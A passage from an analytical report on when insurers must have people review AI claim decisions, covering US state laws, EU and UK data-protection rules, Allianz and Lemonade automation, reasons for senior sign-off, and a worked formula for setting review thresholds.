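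Harm has a narrow meaning here. Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), defines the degree of potential harm as the severity of the economic impact on the consumer. An October 2023 NAIC draft defined an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that hurts the consumer in a way that breaks the regulator's standards. Under that definition, correctly refusing a claim is not an adverse outcome, even if the refusal is unwelcome.

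Texas went further in June 2026. In *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), the Texas Department of Insurance says it expects "a person to review and agree with all decisions before action is taken" whenever an insurer uses AI to make a consequential decision. Taken literally, this covers payments as well as refusals, but the bulletin does not define "consequential". An insurer could argue that paying a $300 claim in full harms no one, but the department might answer that paying out money is itself consequential. The department also says it does not aim to prescribe specific practices, so it is unclear how binding the expectation is. An insurer that pays Texan claims automatically would be wise to ask the department before assuming that claims paid in full are exempt.

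The same bulletin reminds insurers that Texas lets only licensed people carry out certain acts, including investigating and adjusting losses. It does not explain how that rule applies to a program that does both.

### Health insurance

States have been strictest about health insurance, where a refusal can mean that a patient goes without treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own provider, the patient's medical history and the particular circumstances. The software also may not base its findings solely on data about groups of patients. This rule addresses the complaint about nH Predict, which compared each patient with millions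 of others.

The California law is mostly about refusals, but one sentence requires a professional to make every "determination of medical necessity", which on its own could include approvals. The surrounding text is about refusing, delaying and changing care, so it seems more natural to read the sentence as applying only to those decisions.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or a request for treatment on medical grounds. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software as well as a junior colleague. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's summary, Texas law on utilization review (checks on whether treatment is necessary) prohibits using AI to make an adverse determination.

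Members of the US House of Representatives want a national ban on refusals of this kind by AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

### Florida's House Bill 527

Florida came close to extending the idea to most insurers, including workers' compensation insurers and health maintenance organisations. Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), the final House text of HB 527, would have let them use AI to process claims and to recommend approving, reducing or refusing them. But a "qualified human professional" would have had to make any decision to refuse all or part of a claim or to reduce the payment.

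When AI had helped with the claim, this person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the system, review the accuracy of its output, and then determine that the money was not payable. The insurer would have had to record who decided, when and on what basis. Each refusal letter would have included a way to contact that person and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

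The bill required the professional to have legal authority to adjust or refuse the claim, but not any particular seniority. It also set no dollar threshold, so it would have treated the refusal of $80 the same as the refusal of $800,000.

Two details of the drafting would have caused trouble. First, the text does not define "reduce a claim payment", so subtracting a $1,000 deductible might count as a reduction. An insurer could then hardly pay any ordinary property claim automatically. Second, the final text dropped algorithms. An earlier version had covered them along with AI and machine learning, according to its staff analysis, Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). An insurer might have argued that the bill no longer covered a program with a few fixed rules, like the one used to accuse unemployed people in Michigan of fraud, although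 the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to leave room for dispute.

The sponsor, Representative Hillary Cassel, is a lawyer who has represented policyholders. Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) says she cited both the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive and reports that most of the company's AI refusals contained errors. If she meant the 90% figure from the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it is weak support because it covers only appealed refusals. In WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025), she argues that nobody should have a claim refused "based solely on an automated output", a principle someone could accept even if the software were fairly accurate. Groups representing hospitals and doctors, who submit many claims, backed the bill.

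Insurers' associations told the committee that the bill could make it harder to settle claims quickly and that Florida law already required fair handling. Insurance Journal reports that Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association also said AI can reduce errors. In its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026), Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, objected to the extra records, disclosures and manual review the bill would require, and predicted slower claims and higher costs.

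The bill left insurers free to approve claims in seconds, which weakens the objection about speed. Florida House of Representatives staff noted that the committee had clarified this point. Refusals would have cost more, because a handler who must analyse each one independently saves little time by having the system's answer. The staff called the cost to insurers indeterminate. On errors, *InsClaimBench* found that experts did much better than the models, but it did not test tired handlers with heavy caseloads, so Passmore may be right about some claims departments.

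According to WUSF, the state's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, submit to audits and employ someone who understands the system. He left the question of a ban to the legislature.

The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026. The Senate received it and referred it to its Rules Committee that day, and it died there on 13 March with no Senate vote recorded, according to Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The Senate's own version died in another committee on the same day. A similar bill, Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025), had died the year before. The idea could return. In November 2026 the House's new Speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to act on AI and set up a committee for it, according to CBS News' *Florida House Speaker warns of AI risks as Legislature opens*.

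A narrower proposal in New Jersey, Assembly Bill 5494, would stop car, home and flood insurers from using AI to make the final decision to refuse a claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (CollisionWeek, *New Jersey Bill Would Bar Insurers from Using AI to Make Final*, 2026). The bill was introduced on 14 September. It had one sponsor and had gone no further than its first committee when CollisionWeek reported on it.

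### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

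Refusing to pay an insurance claim plainly has a legal effect, because it denies the claimant money under a contract. Paying a claim also has a legal effect, because it discharges the debt, so Article 22 does not clearly exempt decisions to pay.

The exceptions treat the shop owner and the tailor differently. If both lived in Munich and traded in their own names, the insurer could argue that an automated decision on her claim was necessary for her contract. It has no contract with the tailor, so for him it would need his consent or a specific law. (A limited company has no rights under Article 22, which protects only people.)

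Germany has such a law, and it treats granting a claim differently from refusing one. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lifts the Article 22 right for decisions about benefits under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the person's request. The claimant need not be the policyholder, so the section can cover the tailor too. It also permits automated decisions that apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, but if the insurer pays less than the person asked for, it must tell them and offer human intervention.

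An insurer cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee give final approval. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision because the bank drew strongly on it.

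The same reasoning could apply to a claims recommendation. If handlers almost always follow the system's figure, or their employer disciplines them for departing from it, a court may find that the system made the decision. An insurer that runs its own tool could argue that its case is different because SCHUFA involved two companies. But UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as only a guide resembles SCHUFA's defence, and an EU court would ask what employees actually did with the prediction.

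The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems that decide private insurance claims. Home, car and pet insurance are not on the list. The list does include public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce or take back benefits, so a European version of Michigan's system would probably count as high-risk. The main duties for listed uses do not yet apply in December 2026, because an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

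In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to the AI uses that the list leaves out. Under the opinion, insurers should assess each system's risk, including its effect on customers and how independently it operates, and match their controls to that risk. The controls include good data, records, human oversight and explanations suited to the audience. The opinion does not require a person to approve every claim, but an insurer that lets a system refuse claims alone would have more to justify than one whose system only pays them.

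### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with new provisions, which have applied since February 2026. A company may now automate a significant decision without fitting it into one of the old exceptions. Tight limits remain on decisions that use health data or other especially sensitive data. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it.

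"Significant" again means having a legal effect or a similarly serious one. A decision is exempt from these rules only if a person was meaningfully involved in it, so approval by someone who just clicks through a list of recommendations may not exempt it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, has no separate rules for claims handled by AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Its older claims rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer whose system underpays one customer in ten would struggle to comply with either, regardless of how many people approved each settlement.

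### Refusal, effect and the size of the sum

None of these rules sets a sum above which a person must decide.

| Rule | When a person must take part | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Before refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Yes |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Before refusing on medical grounds | Yes |
| Texas utilization review law | Before an adverse determination | Yes |
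| Texas bulletin B-0003-26 | Before acting on any "consequential" AI decision | Yes, as guidance |
| Florida HB 527 | Before refusing or reducing a payment | No, died in March 2026 |
| New Jersey A5494 | For the final decision to refuse | No, introduced in September 2026 |
| GDPR Article 22 | When a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, often on request | Yes |
| German Data Protection Act, section 37 | On request, when the insurer pays less than the medical bill it received | Yes |
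| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request, after a significant decision | Yes |

The amounts of money in these rules are mostly penalties. The size of a claim can still matter indirectly. Refusing a €40 claim may not affect anyone significantly, apart from its legal effect, and under the American model bulletin the strength of the controls should depend partly on how severe the economic impact is. But this measures the sum by its effect on the claimant. Losing $900 may be a disaster for a person with no savings, yet the claim would never reach the insurer's threshold for senior sign-off, which is set to protect the insurer's money.

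The rules also differ from senior approval in the qualifications they require of the person who decides. California requires a clinician, and Florida would have required someone authorised to adjust claims. An executive who can approve a million-dollar settlement but has no medical training would not satisfy California's law when refusing a $200 scan. A company that operates in several of these places therefore needs one rule for refusals and reductions, based on who is competent to make them, and a separate one for large payments.

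### Allianz and the spoiled food

Allianz has described its Project Nemo in Australia several times, which makes it a useful test of how an insurer puts this into practice. The company uses the example of an imaginary customer in Adelaide called Laura. A storm cuts her power for 20 hours, food worth 250 Australian dollars spoils, and she files a claim online.

The seven agents check Laura's policy, look for a matching storm and signs of fraud, and calculate the sum. An employee then decides on the payment. None of these steps proves that Laura had 250 dollars' worth of food in her fridge. A storm over Adelaide makes her claim plausible, and Allianz largely takes her word for the rest. That seems sensible for claims this small, since sending someone to inspect the food would cost more than most of them are worth.

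According to Allianz, customers ask for no more than 500 Australian dollars in 95% of cases, so the system's limit of that amount covers nearly all claims of this type. Its main effect is to keep unusual claims, such as one for a freezer full of lobster, away from the system.

Allianz's accounts of the project do not all make clear whether a person approves every payment or only reviews refusals. In the fullest account, Maria Janssen of Allianz Services says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated," and an employee decides at the end of Laura's claim whether she gets her money. In March 2026, however, Allianz described human oversight of the same system by mentioning only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers. The Australian company's April announcement of an award, Allianz Australia (2026), describes automating the claims but does not mention who approves them.

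These accounts are consistent, since an insurer could have an employee confirm each payment and send the doubtful claims to someone more experienced. Allianz may also have relaxed the first check after some months of good results. The best-supported reading is that Allianz designed the system so that a person approves every payment. Its later pages do not repeat or withdraw that.

The published times fit this reading. The agents finish in under five minutes, but customers wait from some hours up to a day for the result, and an employee's queue would explain part of the gap. The size of the improvement is less certain. Allianz put the old processing time at four days or more on one page and around seven days on another. One page also reports an 80% reduction as achieved, while Allianz Australia says the system "has the potential" to deliver it.

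### Pet insurance and Lemonade

In Allianz's German pet insurance, the system completes 49.7% of claims without any employee involved. Allianz says it can pay invoices within four hours. Instead of approving these claims beforehand, staff check samples of the results, and a person takes over if a customer complains. Allianz tells customers in its privacy notices that the system may handle a claim fully automatically.

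Pet claims suit automation for legal as well as practical reasons. Section 37 clearly allows the system to grant a request in full, and the strictest part of the GDPR rarely applies because a dog's diagnosis is not health data about a person. A similar system for human patients would face far more restrictions.

Allianz calls its general approach "human in the loop", a phrase it uses for several arrangements. In the food claims, an employee decides before Allianz pays. In the pet claims, employees check a sample afterwards. When Allianz announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, it applied the phrase to staff who take over in sensitive or very complex cases. Its page on automatic pet payments also calls employees "the final decisionmakers", which can be true of those payments only in the sense that an employee could overrule the system later. Anyone who uses "human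 in the loop" in a contract or policy document should specify which arrangement they mean.

Lemonade, an American insurer of homes, renters and pets, said in its 2020 share prospectus that its claims bot, AI Jim, handled about a third of claims from start to finish, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". The company has since reported an automated share of about 55%.

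In May 2021, after critics objected to Lemonade saying it could spot fraud in customers' videos, the company said it had never let AI reject claims and never would. That seems to conflict with the prospectus. The bot may have declined claims through fixed rules that Lemonade did not count as AI, for example when the loss was smaller than the deductible. If so, customers still received refusals that no person had reviewed, and the statement was true only under the company's definition of AI. Florida's bill would have allowed a similar loophole after lawmakers dropped algorithms from it.

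Allianz's 49.7% and Lemonade's 55% may measure different things. The companies insure different losses, and neither percentage measures how many customers received less than they claimed. To find out, a regulator or a company buying such a system could ask for separate counts of claims automatically paid in full, automatically paid in part, automatically refused, and passed to a person, with the usual waiting time for each.

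## Why settlements above a set amount go to a senior person

Companies required senior sign-off long before they had AI, mainly to protect their own money. Sedgwick, which administers the California courts' claims, describes settlement authority on its blog *Peer Dialogues* as a financial control meant to stop employers and insurers from settling claims for more than their true value. Managers also defend the rule by arguing that large claims are difficult or that staff might steal. Some of these reasons justify basing approval on the settlement amount much better than others, and AI changes several of them.

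### A few claims hold much of the money

Suppose an insurer settles 10,000 claims in a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Number of claims | Size of each | Total | Share of claims | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | $1,000 | $9.0 million | 90% | 21% |
| 950 | $10,000 | $9.5 million | 9.5% | 22% |
| 50 | $500,000 | $25.0 million | 0.5% | 57% |

A senior manager who spends five hours on each of the 50 largest claims reviews $25 million in 250 hours, or $100,000 an hour. Checking the 9,000 smallest claims at 20 minutes each would take 3,000 hours and cover $3,000 an hour. An insurer with only a few people of her experience would waste their time by assigning them the small claims.

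Real claim costs can be much less concentrated in a few large claims than those in the invented book. The State of Maine's *100 Most Costly Claims* found that the costliest 0.4% of the state's workers' compensation claims over five years made up 9.3% of the cost. Those claims cost roughly 23 times the average, while a $500,000 claim in the invented book is about 115 times the average. Claims Journal's *Workers’ Comp Mega Claims Total $1B-Plus Yearly, Multiagency Study Shows* (2024) reports that, across several American states, claims above $2 million were far less than 1% of workers' compensation claims and a little over 2% of the money. PCRB's *Risk Management & Workplace Safety Research* reports that their share is growing.

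Health insurance looks more like the invented book. SHRM's *Costliest Claims Put Outsized Burden on Health Plans* describes a survey of 26 large employers in which 1.2% of plan members accounted for 31% of spending. But these figures are per person, and one person's $122,000 may consist of dozens of bills, each below the threshold. A company should draw up the table above from its own claims before relying on this argument.

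The argument still holds when AI makes the first decision, because a mistaken $500,000 payment costs the same whether a person or an AI made it. But it assumes that errors on smaller claims stay small in total. When a hundred handlers value claims, some pay too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancel out. If an AI system keeps misreading the same clause, its errors add up. If it overpaid each of the 950 mid-sized claims by $600, the insurer would lose $570,000, more than the value of one large claim, and none of those claims would reach the senior manager.

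### A settlement is hard to undo

In England and the United States, a settlement generally binds both sides even if one of them badly misjudged the claim, since the purpose of settling is to stop arguing about who was right. A court may set it aside if both sides relied on the same mistaken belief about a basic fact, if one side knew that the other had made a slip in the terms, or if one side lied. An insurer that agreed to pay too much because its system misread an exclusion usually could not prove any of these.

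Even with proof of dishonesty, an insurer can wait years to undo a settlement. In 2003 Zurich paid about £135,000 to settle Colin Hayward's claim for a back injury at work. Two years later his neighbours told his employer that he had recovered long before the settlement. Zurich sued, and a judge found that an honest claim would have been worth £14,720. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Zurich Insurance v Hayward* that the insurer could undo the settlement.

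An insurer has a better chance of recovering money it paid by mistake if there was no settlement agreement. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), a life insurer had paid a widow on a policy that had lapsed because her husband missed a premium. Its directors had known about the lapse but said they had forgotten. The English court held that someone who pays under a genuine mistake of fact can recover the money, however careless he was, unless he chose to pay without caring whether the facts were true.

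That distinction creates a problem for insurers that settle claims automatically. An insurer that pays every claim under $500 without asking for proof has arguably chosen not to inquire, and a claimant could argue this if the insurer asks for the money back. English law also protects people who spent the money in good faith and would be worse off if they had to repay it. American rules vary by state, and many states restrict the recovery of voluntary payments. In practice, few insurers would sue a shop owner over $600.

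Even a small settlement stops being reversible once the claimant signs a release. An injured driver who signs one for $1,500 may later find that his sore neck needs surgery. Insurance Thought Leadership's opinion piece *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?* proposes keeping large losses for people and letting AI settle small claims within preset limits if the insurer can reverse the decision. Because a signed release rules out that reversal, an insurer that takes finality seriously would have a person review every injury claim, however small, before asking for a release.

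### Large claims are often difficult

Injuries to the brain, the spine or several parts of the body made up nearly 95% of the very largest American workers' compensation claims but only 16% of claims involving lost working time, according to Claims Journal (2018). Carrier Management (2020) reports that head and brain injuries alone accounted for 30% of claims above $10 million but less than 5% of all claims in most states. Valuing one of these claims requires estimating decades of medical care, and a person who has settled twenty of them will usually do it better than someone who has settled none.

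Size is a poor way to identify difficult claims, though. If one lost-time claim in six involves these serious kinds of injury and far fewer than one in a hundred becomes enormous, most claims for such injuries never get that large. Some also grow slowly. LexisNexis (2024) describes how the body that collects American workers' compensation data separates claims that pass $1 million within two years of the injury from those that take longer. In a slow case, the insurer decides whether to accept the claim and which treatments to pay for while the claim still looks ordinary. If AI makes those early decisions, the senior person sees the claim only after most of the harm has been done.

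A small claim can raise an important question about cover. A $3,000 dispute may depend on an ambiguous sentence that appears in 20,000 other policies, and the insurer would want its best lawyer to read that sentence before a system starts paying or refusing claims based on it. The models in *InsClaimBench* were also weak on medical claims, which is another reason to choose cases for review by type.

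In the United States, a badly handled liability claim can cost the insurer more than the policy limit. If the insurer unreasonably refuses the injured person's offer to settle within the limit and a jury then awards more, courts in many states make the insurer pay the whole award.

The California case of *Crisci v. Security Insurance* (1967) shows how much harm an insurer can do by refusing to settle. One of Rosina Crisci's tenants fell through a broken stair and offered to settle for $9,000. Crisci's policy covered up to $10,000, and she was willing to pay $2,500 of the settlement herself, but the insurer refused. The jury awarded $101,000. The insurer paid its $10,000 and left Crisci with the rest, which ruined her. The state's Supreme Court made the insurer pay the remaining $91,000 and a further $25,000 for her mental suffering.

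A rule requiring senior sign-off on settlements above $10,000 would not have applied to that decision, because the insurer's mistake was declining to pay $9,000. To prevent this, an insurer needs a rule based on what a court might award. Offers to settle near the policy limit often come with a deadline, so any such offer should go to a senior person at once, especially if the AI system recommends turning it down.

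### Staff who steal

A handler who can approve a claim and choose who receives the money can pay himself. Brian Behl, an adjuster at Allianz in Missouri, did this for two and a half years. According to *Former Claims Adjuster Pleads Guilty To Fraud Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri), he could approve claims under $10,000 without a manager's approval. Allianz insured the belongings of employees moving house for work, and it sometimes reimbursed salvage companies that had paid for damaged goods. Behl invented a salvage company, opened a bank account in its name, and reopened old files to add false damage.

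An Allianz employee received more than $400,000 through more than 40 cheques, an average of roughly $10,000 each. That average is consistent with him staying just under his limit, though prosecutors did not say that every cheque was below it. A judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison (Mann, 2013, *Allianz Employee Sentenced To 27 Months For Fraud*).

Other thieves did not need to go near their limits. Paul Massey, an adjuster at Allstate, could issue settlement cheques for up to $100,000 (Claims Journal, 2023). He admitted sending 68 false payments to a cleaning business whose bank account he controlled (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, *Raleigh County Man Sentenced to Prison for Federal Fraud Crimes*). He had to repay $862,871, so the average payment was about $12,700, roughly an eighth of his limit. Halving the limit would probably have made little difference.

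A senior reviewer can also approve a sound settlement and the insurer can still lose the money. Timaahd Barnes, who worked for the insurer CSAA, diverted claim payments to himself about 70 times in ten weeks, according to Insider NJ's *Two People Sentenced to Prison Terms for Insurance Fraud*. He took $390,851, or about $5,600 at a time. The claims themselves were valid, so a manager reviewing them would have found nothing wrong.

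The usual defence is separation of duties, which means dividing the steps so that nobody can complete a payment alone. One employee might open the claim, another approve it, and a third enter the bank details. New Jersey prosecutors allege that John Philbin, a former adjuster at Assurant, did most of these steps himself by inventing 11 claims, assigning them to himself and approving them, at a cost of $191,163, according to Insurance Journal's *Former Adjuster Charged With Creating Then Approving $190K in Fraudulent Claims* (2025). The article reports only the charges, and he is presumed innocent.

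Separating payment from approval fails if one person can do both. Insurance Times' *Employee siphoned money into own account to settle pay-day loans* describes a claims worker, Christian Williams, who went into the office at night and paid himself using his manager's login. Senior staff can also be dishonest. Insurance Times' *Michael Clegg processed fake claims using his friends’ details* reports that Clegg was in charge of a team when he oversaw false payments to three friends.

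Employees can use an AI settlement system to steal. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraud of the Week Devilish Deeds Down in Georgia* (2008) describes how Susan Harper, an adjuster and supervisor, reopened claims in her employer's computer system and replaced the claimant's name with an accomplice's. Someone with the same access today could enter an invented claim for $1,900 and let an automatic system approve it. An employee who controls the settings could also raise the system's limit for an afternoon, switch off a fraud check or add a friend's firm to the list of trusted repairers. A second person should therefore approve every change to the settings or to a payee's bank details, whatever the sum.

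Software can do some of this policing better than managers. Williams's employer caught him when it noticed that two payments had gone to the same bank account. A program can make that comparison for every payment the company sends, and can check the receiving accounts against those of the company's staff.

### Reinsurers and clients

On a large claim, the insurer often bears the loss only up to an agreed sum, called the retention, and a reinsurer pays some or all of the rest. Moore (2013) writes in *Must the Adjuster Ask for Settlement Authority from the Insured?* that most reinsurers want to hear about a claim well before then, for instance when it reaches half the retention. With a retention of $250,000, the insurer would have to send notice at $125,000. If a claim passes the retention unreported, the insurer can face a large audit, and Moore, a consultant who reviews claims files, says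 this happens more often than people might think.

Some reinsurance contracts require the reinsurer's consent before the insurer settles. Without such a clause, the reinsurer often has to follow a proper settlement even if it would have fought the claim. The English Court of Appeal set out the conditions in *Insurance Company of Africa v Scor* (1985). The claim as settled must fall within the reinsurance, and the insurer must have acted honestly and taken "all proper and businesslike steps". The contract in that case also required the reinsurers' approval, and the court held that a settlement made without it did not by itself oblige them to pay.

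It is unclear how this test applies to a settlement by AI. A reinsurer would struggle to object to thousands of small payments by a system that the insurer had tested and kept records for, but it would have a much better argument against a $2 million settlement that no person at the insurer had read. A senior manager's written reasons would help the insurer defend the larger settlement, provided she had actually considered the claim.

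This reason does support a monetary limit, but the contract sets the figure and usually counts the total cost of the claim. If the insurer has already paid an injured worker $200,000, a final settlement of $60,000 takes the claim past a $250,000 retention. Software can track the total and send the notice automatically, but obtaining consent may require a person who can negotiate.

Clients of outside administrators make similar demands. According to Moore, a large employer may require its own written approval for settlements above, say, $50,000, and for any increase in a reserve that has reached $100,000. The money is the employer's, and the use of AI gives the employer no reason to ask for less control.

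### Someone to answer for the decision

EU insurance supervisors have a two-person rule that people sometimes cite in support of senior sign-off. Under guideline 3 of EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance*, at least two of the people who effectively run an insurer should take part in any significant decision before the insurer carries it out. They are board members and the senior managers responsible for high-level decisions, so the shoe shop insurer's claims supervisor would not count. A $500,000 settlement might be significant for a small mutual insurer but hardly for Allianz. The decision to let a system settle half of all pet claims without an employee is much more likely to qualify as significant.

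Guideline 3 may also change. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), EIOPA has consulted on deleting about 83 of its guidelines, including some on governance, and the revised set is due to take effect on 30 January 2027. Anyone who relies on it should check the new text.

Britain places more responsibility on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulator's rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime does not require senior managers to approve individual settlements. A manager who signed all 50 large settlements in the invented book but never asked how the system handled the other 9,950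 could still be penalised.

The Insurance Thought Leadership article argues that accountability needs "someone who can be promoted, demoted, thanked, or fired", which rules out a program. It also says the person whose name is on a decision should be able to defend it without the model's help. That is hard for an executive with ten minutes per file, and a signature alone is not enough. Accountability is mainly a reason to make one person responsible for each AI system, including its refusals and small payments.

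### Delay, distance and low limits

People on both sides of claims complain that approval takes too long. Property Insurance Coverage Law, written by a lawyer for policyholders, describes small cheques for temporary repairs going out quickly while larger payments stall, and customers arguing for weeks with an adjuster who has no power to agree. Sedgwick, which works for employers and insurers, has seen staff put off asking for approval because they are afraid of their managers. It also asks what happens to a settlement that needs the finance chief's approval when that person leaves or falls ill. Neither gives figures, but they describe much the same problem despite their opposing interests.

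Delay costs more, relative to the size of the claim, when claims are smaller. Suppose senior sign-off adds ten days to each claim in the invented book, and the 50 largest are house fires. The insurer pays $200 a day to rent each family somewhere to live, so the delay costs $2,000 a claim and $100,000 in total, which is 0.4% of the $25 million. Suppose the 950 middling claims are for damaged cars, with a hire car at $50 a day. The delay then costs $500 a claim and $475,000 in total, or 5% of the $9.5 million. To justify the delay, senior approval has to reduce overpayment by more than 0.4% of the total value of the house fire claims, or more than 5% of the total for the car claims. Both figures leave out the reviewer's salary, which a full calculation of the threshold would include, and the trouble to the families and drivers.

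A company can shorten the wait and still require senior approval. It can name a deputy for every approver and set a time limit for replies, as the California courts do when a hearing is coming up. It can also send the claimant the undisputed part of the money at once. When a claimant's offer has a deadline, these arrangements protect the insurer too, since a late sign-off could lead to a judgment like the one in Crisci's case.

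Low limits also cause problems. Moore has seen limits of $10,000 at which adjusters spend so much time asking permission that they can hardly do their work. Sedgwick describes examiners with authority up to $25,000 who settled many claims for $24,999 while some much more serious claims languished. Some of the claimants who received $24,999 may have been owed $30,000, and others $20,000. Examiners may settle just below the limit to avoid a conversation with their manager, and an AI system could produce the same result if a company tunes it to escalate as few claims as possible. In either case, the company can check for the problem by counting settlements in the last few hundred dollars below the limit.

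The complaint about distance is harder to answer once AI does the early work. A senior manager who has never met the claimant or seen the building can still give a useful second opinion after a handler has investigated, because she has seen many similar claims and has no stake in the negotiation. But if a system reads the documents, values the loss and sends its recommendation straight to her, she is the first person to consider the claim, and she may be relying on a summary the same system wrote. An insurer that wants a second opinion on large claims has to keep a handler between the system and the senior manager.

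### Which reasons justify a limit on the sum

The strongest reason for a limit based on the sum is the concentration of money, because that argument is about the sum itself. Obligations to reinsurers and clients come next, although their contracts set the figure. Finality gives some support, since an irreversible mistake costs more when it is larger, and so does accountability. Difficulty gives little support. Theft by staff gives almost none, since Massey and Barnes took hundreds of thousands of dollars in payments that few companies would send to an executive for approval.

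| Reason | Support for a limit on the sum | Test that fits the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of money | Strong | The sum the company is about to pay |
| Reinsurers and clients | Strong | Total cost of the claim, at the figure in the contract |
| Finality | Moderate | Whether the claimant will sign a release, above all for an injury |
| Accountability | Moderate | A named person for each system and type of claim |
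| Difficulty | Weak | Type of injury, disputed cover, or an offer near the policy limit |
| Theft by staff | Very weak | Separate duties for every payment and every change of settings |

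## Calculating the threshold

A few large claims account for much of the money, so it makes sense to send large claims to someone senior. A company still has to decide whether "large" means $5,000 or $500,000. The right threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much money it saves, and the company can estimate both from its own claims.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the shoe shop's insurer lets its system settle claims alone and wants to know which ones a handler should check first. A check costs $60 of the handler's time. The system gets 5% of claims wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer 40% of the sum on average. The handler catches 60% of the mistakes. (These figures are invented too.)

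On a $1,000 claim, the insurer can expect to lose 5% of 40% of $1,000, or $20. A handler's check prevents 60% of that loss, so it saves $12 on average but costs $60. On a $10,000 claim, the check still costs $60 but saves $120. It breaks even on a claim of $5,000.

Let A be that sum, c the cost of a review, p the chance that the AI is wrong, s the share of the sum lost when it is, and d the chance that the reviewer catches the error. The review saves p × s × d × A on average. It breaks even when this equals c, so

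A = c / (p × s × d) = $60 / (0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60) = $5,000.

Multiplying p, s and d gives 0.012, so a review saves 1.2 cents for every dollar in the claim. The threshold is the cost of a review divided by that saving.

Under the formula, the threshold rises when handlers catch fewer errors, because each review is worth less. If they catch only 20% of errors, the saving drops to 0.4 cents per dollar and the threshold rises to $15,000. On a $10,000 claim, a handler who catches 60% of errors saves $120, while one who catches 20% saves $40, which is less than the check costs. A manager who discovers that her handlers miss most errors would therefore do better to improve the reviews than to lower the threshold so that they see more claims.

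The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a correct sum to a wrong one. If the handler does this to 1% of the sums that the system got right, and each mistake also costs 40% of the sum, the net saving falls to about 0.8 cents per dollar and the threshold rises to about $7,300. If he does it to slightly more than 3% of them, his mistakes cost as much as his corrections save, and no claim is large enough to justify his review.

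### Adding a senior review

The handler's check leaves 40% of the errors in place, so 2% of the claims he has checked are still wrong. Suppose a senior manager can review a claim for $600 and catches half of these remaining errors. Her review breaks even at

$600 / (0.02 × 0.40 × 0.50) = $150,000.

The insurer would then let the system settle claims up to $5,000, have a handler check larger ones, and require senior sign-off above $150,000. On the shoe shop's $20,200 claim, the handler's check saves about $242 on average. A senior review would save a further $81 but cost $600.

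The quality of the first check affects both thresholds. If the handler catches only 20% of errors, 4% of the claims reaching the manager are wrong and her threshold falls to $75,000. The insurer then pays $600 per review for her to find mistakes that a good $60 check would have found. The $75,000 figure assumes that she still catches half of the remaining errors, which may be optimistic if the handler missed them because they were hard to see.

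The cost of a review includes the cost of waiting for it. In the earlier example of house fires, ten days of waiting cost the insurer $2,000 a claim in rent. This brings the total cost of the manager's review to $2,600 and raises her threshold to $650,000. Her review of a $500,000 fire would save $2,000 on average, for a net loss of $600. If she answers within two days, the total cost drops to $1,000 and the threshold to $250,000, and the same review has an average net saving of $1,000.

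### Finding the four numbers

There is little published data on what a review costs. Mahlow and Wagner (2016), in *Process Efficiency in Insurance Claims Management*, note that insurers typically do not disclose detailed figures for claim handling costs. A company therefore has to measure how long its own reviewers take, including time spent on phone calls and on questions they send back.

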